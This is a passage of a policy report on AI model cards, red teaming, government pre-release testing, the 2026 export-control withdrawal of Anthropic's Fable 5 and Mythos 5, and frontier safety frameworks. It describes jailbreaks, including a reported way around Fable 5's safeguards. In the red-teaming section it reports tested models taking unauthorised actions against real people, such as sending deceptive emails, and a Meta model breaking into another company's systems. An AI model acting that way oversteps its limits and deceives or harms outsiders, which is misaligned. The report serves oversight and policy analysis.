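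Rivals reacted to Grok 4 more sharply than governments did. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that releasing the model without documentation broke with the practice of other major developers. Although both worked for competitors, their complaints are evidence that people in the industry considered it normal to publish a card at release, which could matter in a negligence case. The strongest political response concerned Google. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of breaking its international commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. No government fined either company or restricted its model.

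Google did better with its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card in November 2025, the same month it released the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the card contains more essential information than the company's earlier cards.

### From template to legal duty

Lawyers and engineers saw early on that model cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) took the headings proposed by Mitchell and colleagues and matched its own version of the cards to documentation duties in the draft law. The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and the code of practice published in July 2025 includes a Model Documentation Form for the purpose. The form has eight parts:

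- General information: the provider, the model's name and release dates, and any earlier model it builds on.
- Model properties: architecture, number of parameters, and the kinds of input and output it handles.
- Distribution and licences: where customers can get the model, and on what terms.
- Use: intended and prohibited uses, and the hardware and software needed.
- Training process: the main steps and the reasons for important design choices.
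- Data: type, origin, quantity and selection, with measures to detect unsuitable sources and bias.
- Computing resources: training time and the amount of computation.
- Energy: consumption in training, and the computation needed to run the model.

The index found companies most secretive about several of these subjects. But the provider does not have to publish the form. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, and national authorities can request the information they need for their work. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of answers, without the figures on training computation or energy. Regulators can therefore get information that a public card usually lacks, while a customer or journalist may learn nothing new. The Act also exempts most free and open-source models from this documentation duty, so many developers on Hugging Face can still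 leave sections blank.

The Act separately requires a public summary of training data. In the template for Grok 4.5, as updated by Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI ticked a box for more than a million hours of video and described some of it as clips from X, its social media platform. These entries show the rough scale but not which videos the company used.

US state law puts more emphasis on publication. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute lets a developer put all this in a system card or model card. Model cards, which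 Mitchell and colleagues proposed as good practice, are now named in a law with penalties.

New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

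### The first disputes under California law

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a newsletter, noted the next day that the model had no card. The card is dated 14 July, with a revision dated 20 July. The six-day delay, which would have been unremarkable in 2025, may violate SB 53 if Grok 4.5 is large enough to count as a frontier model and SpaceXAI had not published the required information elsewhere. No enforcement action over the delay appears to have followed.

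The dispute over OpenAI's system cards is about what they contain. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, looked for these tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cards contain none. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

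OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. California's attorney general would have to decide whether an assessment under a different framework satisfies the law. But the Midas Project could make its accusation from public documents alone, because OpenAI had named specific tiers.

In an earlier dispute, OpenAI had used a system card to interpret its own rules. The Midas Project argued in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the intent in the system card. In the card, OpenAI had written that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which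 it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. A company that can interpret a rule in the same document that reports its compliance has considerable leeway to conclude that it complied.

The California attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Deception law and SB 53 could both apply to a false statement in a card, but the state would still need evidence from inside the company to prove that a published test result was false.

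### What readers can compare and check

Readers of model cards can compare whether developers name their outside testers, but the names don't show how long the testers had or what they could examine. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI credits the firms Artificial Analysis, Datacurve and Mercor with running several tests of coding and office work, but the card's contents list includes no section on outside safety testing. The 2025 index credited OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google or xAI, with naming the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risk.

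Test scores are comparable when developers use the same public test. CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce crashes and build working attacks for known software flaws. SpaceXAI reports 80.4% for Grok 4.5, 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It took the rivals' figures from OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, using results without safeguards where available. The three models are probably at a similar level, and differences in how each company ran the test could account for gaps of a few points.

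There is often no common test for safeguards. SpaceXAI measures refusals of harmful hacking requests with HackerBench, a private benchmark it wrote. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some of them drawn from real use of its products. Real requests may make a better test than invented ones, but outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's test. Readers also cannot tell from the two companies' results whose model is safer.

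The Grok 4.5 card also reports the same pair of scores on two different benchmarks. SpaceXAI lists 38.4% for its own model and 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 on both RelBench, which tests predictions from databases, and DeepSearchQA, which tests answering questions by searching for information. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, and readers would need the test records to tell which.

Accurate numbers can also mislead. If a developer tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons with five sets of instructions and the scores range from 20% to 60%, a card can report only the 20% without containing a false figure. The developer might also have tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that some developers had stated that they ran their final safety tests on the released version,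 while others had not mentioned it. SpaceXAI states that it did so for most of its Grok 4.5 results, but readers have to trust that statement.

A model can also score highly because its training data included the test questions and answers. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluations.

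## Red teaming and testing before release

Many of the safety results in system cards come from red teaming and other tests that developers run before release. All 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments promised to red-team their models, and the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. Neither text sets out how long testers should have, how much access they need or what result should stop a release, so developers mostly decide these things themselves.

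### How a red-teaming exercise works

The developer first decides what to test and for which dangers. Most AI products combine a model with safeguards, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products built on one model and released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, for a small group of cybersecurity partners, had fewer. Testing the model without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past them, while testing the finished product shows how hard it is to get past them. A company that did only one of these tests could still say it had red-teamed its model.

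The developer then chooses the testers. Its own staff know the system best, but they work for the company that wants to release it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's teams tested Fable 5's safeguards alongside the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations.

The developer also controls what testers can access. Safeguards in the public version may hide a dangerous ability, so specialists often want to test a version without them. Disabling safeguards creates other risks. In July 2026 the UK institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and key safeguards disabled. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations,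 including sending deceptive emails. A Meta model broke into another company's systems after an outside testing firm misconfigured its test environment.

The planned launch date usually limits the time for testing. OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-4o internally in a week, whereas Anthropic reports thousands of hours of work on Fable 5's safeguards. Hours are a crude measure of testing, though, because ten people working 40-hour weeks reach 2,000 hours in five weeks and learn little if they all try the same thing.

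Testers then need a rule for what counts as a finding. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, which suggests that one is hard to find, but Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

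The testers report to the developer, whose managers decide what to fix, what to publish and whether to delay the release. Outside testers can usually recommend a delay but not impose one.

### Two cards, two kinds of test

SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show how loosely companies can use the term "red teaming". SpaceXAI's refusal test and OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models both check whether a model misbehaves when provoked, but they use different questions, scoring and points of comparison.

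Sets of prepared requests also measure something different from a persistent human attacker, who changes approach after each refusal. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Real attempts to misuse a model are not independent, because the model may refuse the same request every time and a person may learn from each failure. A product with a 99% refusal rate could therefore be very hard to misuse, or a determined person could misuse it in an afternoon. Only skilled testers with enough time can determine which is true, and a company can report the 99% without running such a test.

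### Attempts to write a common method

NIST has a general framework for managing AI risk, but most of its more specific guidance on testing is still in draft. It published drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and January 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The document advises developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure that risk and manage it before deployment, but lets them decide what level of risk is acceptable. In January 2026 NIST published a draft on how to choose and run automated benchmark tests and report the results.

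A newer draft deals with uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task. NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. The draft's title refers to "SI-Driven Uplift", where SI apparently stands for super intelligence, and the unit responsible, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now appears on the website as CAISSI. A simple measure of uplift is

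uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

In a hypothetical trial, 25 of 100 volunteers complete a task with a new model and 10 of 100 do so with an ordinary search engine. The difference, or uplift, is 15 percentage points. If the comparison group may also use last year's AI models, and 22 of them succeed, the uplift falls to 3 points, although the new model is equally capable. Two companies can therefore run careful trials and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different comparison groups, so a standard would have to specify choices like this one.

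Developers are also working on shared methods, partly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic noted in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools already allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
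- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

The first criterion scores a model by comparing it with existing tools, so it favours a developer whose rivals' models can already do the same thing. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure added danger, but it also means that the acceptable level of risk rises whenever any company releases a more dangerous model.

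### Governments become testers

Governments began testing models while these methods were still unsettled. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. In August 2024 the American institute, part of NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model and published reports on both.

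In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI later renegotiated its two existing agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

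The two institutes get better access than most outside testers, and the developer does not pay or manage their testers. But the developer chooses whether to take part, and neither institute can block a release. The Congressional Research Service adds that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every frontier developer.

Publication became less certain in June 2026. Senator Budd's office (2026) released his letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the order and that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to explain reports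 that the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements. NIST's website has since listed CAISI's work on Chinese models, including one released in August, so the halt was not complete, but customers of American developers have had fewer findings to read.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave other agencies a leading role in testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, do not count towards that threshold.

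The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help select "trusted partners" that receive it early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public could wait longer. Press reports usually describe the period simply as coming before release.

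The section ends by stating that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers may decline to take part in a voluntary scheme.

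### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and three days after Anthropic released the models, the Commerce Department restricted both models by other means. It sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

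Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and that Anthropic did not take the government's request to fix the problem seriously enough. Several sources added that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the new order.

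Anthropic disputes both the danger and the account of its behaviour. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these findings are correct, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no advantage over using tools already on the market.

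The two accounts of what the jailbreak unlocked cannot both be right, and neither side has published enough evidence to show which is. Kessler told the committee that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed such risks. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A published CAISI assessment could have resolved this apparent contradiction.

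The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also describes the export regulations as a strained fit.

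On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

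The same day, Anthropic announced new commitments to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for the tests. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these commitments, a specific threat that the White House pledges of 2023 lacked.

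### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through the final version with companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, and that companies outside the process could not see it.

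Nolan's sources described some of the framework's contents. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments where even the developer's staff have limited access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Some of their makers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

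Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. The group complains that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may release, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

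Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records identify trusted partners that the government had cleared to receive a model early. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. The second reason is a plausible ground for withholding the names, but it does not explain why developers outside the process cannot read the rules. In August, a White House official suggested to Axios that the framework's text was unclassified.

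### Is it licensing?

Critics from different political camps call the result a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that several steps together created one, though no single step did. Its main example besides Anthropic is OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street also wrote of a "de facto licensing regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing, because the decision was arbitrary and came after release.

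The administration can answer on formal grounds that no law obliges a developer to submit a model, and that the clause disclaiming licensing limits only its own section of the order. The order also preserves agencies' existing powers, including those over exports. Among the critics, the Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action over Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic itself wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases.

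Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the critics. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said that any company thinking of avoiding the order's process now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. A company that saw a rival lose its newest products for 19 days will take that seriously. No developer appears to have openly refused since, so nobody knows how the government would respond, and a court might reject its use of export law. But for the few companies with the strongest closed models, early access is no longer voluntary in the ordinary sense.

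Official pressure of this kind can make a practice nearly universal without making it a standard. With a published standard, developers can find out before release what they must do, rivals can adopt the same practice, and auditors or courts can check a company's conduct against the text. A company that complies also gets a legal benefit, such as the EU's presumption of conformity or the defence in Texas law. The 2026 order, by contrast, expressly creates no right or benefit that a company could enforce against the government. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this did not protect Anthropic three days later.

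The government can publish its rules for reviewing models while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls on encryption have long used public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes that the government publish the abilities that trigger a review and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Reviews would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal, and the government would publish the number and outcomes of its reviews each year. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

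## Frontier safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a company states in advance what it will do if tests show that one of its models is dangerous. It names the dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the safeguards it will apply if they do. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by December 2025. Three US states have since passed laws that require the largest developers to have one.

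### From threshold to decision

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks and quotes from each. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example of how one works.

A frontier safety framework starts from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice.

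The company then needs a test for whether a model has reached the threshold. In a hypothetical trial, a developer gives 100 biology graduates a harmless planning exercise that calls for similar skills. Half use only tools from 2021 and score 20 out of 100 on average. The other half also use the new model and average 45. If the developer decided beforehand that a gain of 20 points was meaningful, the model has reached the threshold.

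OpenAI's framework requires security controls for a model at the High threshold while the company is still developing it, and forbids release until other safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For example, the company might add classifiers that block dangerous biology questions, then ask red-teamers to try to get past them.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power. When a model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", the company must apply safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

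The result of the process can depend on a cut-off that the public never sees. Either 20 or 30 points would fit the word "meaningful", but if the hypothetical developer had chosen 30 instead of 20, the same model would have fallen below the threshold and gone on sale without the extra safeguards.

### Three frameworks become twelve

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

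The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The nine newcomers were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and that Samsung's document was about AI that runs on devices. The other six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

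Three of those six, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek and told all three to publish a full safety framework. Some Chinese companies signed the pledge, but none of those that METR and the institute examined had published a full framework.

### What spread and what did not

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks.

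| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
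| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Every company reserved the right to update its framework, which places no burden on the company and can weaken everything else in the document. Fewer companies accepted conditions that could stop a project. The least common element was a safeguard against tests that underestimate a model's capabilities. It is also one of the most important, because such a test can place a model below a threshold it has crossed. METR counted whether an element was present, not how strong it was, so a vague plan to explore outside oversight could count the same as a firm one.

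The thresholds also differ, so a model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction was the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. G42's threshold for biological weapons refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps people with low to medium resources cause more harm than they could without generative AI.

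OpenAI and Google DeepMind solve one problem with measuring uplift by comparing a model with the tools people had before modern chatbots. With this baseline, a rival's dangerous release does not make their own models look safer.

Companies also chose different dangers to cover. Meta's framework covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Cohere's focuses on more everyday harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

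Companies have therefore adopted the format much more widely than the content. An outsider can check whether a company has a framework and whether it contains thresholds, but cannot compare two companies' conduct against a common threshold. An industry standard would allow that comparison.

### Why competitors copied

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first to follow Anthropic, and both adopted the same basic design within eight months, which fits imitation well. But they may have been copying METR's proposal as much as Anthropic's policy, and the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its 2023 summit.

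A government request better explains the next nine frameworks. All nine came after the Seoul summit, and several appeared around the Paris summit deadline. But eight of the 20 signatories did not publish a framework that METR counted, and they faced no penalty. The request seems to have influenced mainly companies that had other reasons to comply.

Shared staff may partly explain why the earliest frameworks resemble one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and METR's founder had worked there too. This explanation is less convincing for the frameworks of Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

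Companies may also have been preparing for expected laws. California's legislature passed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Expected laws therefore explain the later revisions better than the original documents. Mistral fits this explanation poorly, because it is a French company subject to the EU's rules but still had no full framework when the institute graded it.

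Most likely, a few developers with close ties shared an idea, governments then turned it into a pledge with a deadline, and approaching laws gave companies a reason to write more. The evidence is mostly about timing, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

### Retreat from the promise to pause

The strictest part of Anthropic's original policy was a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable.

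Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic kept this appendix in version 3.4 in July 2026.

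The Anthropic employee who led the revision defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee regretted that people had come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and said that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. That can happen when a company sets a detailed requirement before anyone understands the problem, then works to meet it instead of reducing the danger. The employee welcomed the risk reports and the move towards outside review, and hoped other companies would make similar changes.

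The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The criticism is serious because the promise mattered most in the situation Anthropic described, when competitors were moving fast and no law restrained them.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made their restraint depend on what competitors do. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

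The argument for letting a developer relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a dangerous model is that the developer's restraint then prevents less harm and still loses it customers. But suppose developers A and B both have a clause allowing this and developer C has no framework. If C releases a dangerous model, A and B may both relax their safeguards, although neither would have done so first, and the least careful developer then sets the level of protection for all three.

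Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's review panel, went further, saying companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The policy changes alone do not prove that, since a company that drops a promise to pause may still pause, but outsiders can no longer hold it to the promise. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

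### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers for its index up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators, four of which covered safety frameworks. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Safety framework | Overall | Overall, winter 2025 |
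|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

The reviewers mainly criticised the frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, and for leaving unclear who has the authority to stop a release. For example, they could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt deployment without the agreement of senior executives.

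The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group, and one of its reviewers runs Encode, which sponsored California's SB 53. The individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud earned a D- without having published a framework. The institute attributes their grades largely to Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek, which operates under the same regulation, received an F. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, although the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too wide to dismiss.

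SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies' frameworks match risk management in established industries. In its 2025 ratings, no company scored above 35%. SaferAI mostly judges what companies write, so a company that ignores an ambitious framework could score higher than one that follows a modest framework.

### SB 53 makes the framework binding

California's SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which experts commissioned by the governor recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

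The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models used only internally. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

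The $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of a company and its affiliates, so a developer cannot avoid it by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The computing threshold includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer does not have to adopt any particular one, and gains no legal protection if it does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to meet the resulting standards. Those standards could draw on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments.

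Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. Staff who work on such risks have legal protection if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities.

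Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The ban on false statements also excludes statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

SB 53 lets developers follow federal rules in place of California's only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. If a developer chooses to follow the designated rules, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting section. If it then breaks those rules, it also violates SB 53. Developers must still publish and follow a framework.

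OpenAI (2025) had asked for much more in an August 2025 letter to California, proposing that the state treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A developer could then have met its duties under the state law by signing a federal testing agreement, even if that agreement did not require it to publish anything.

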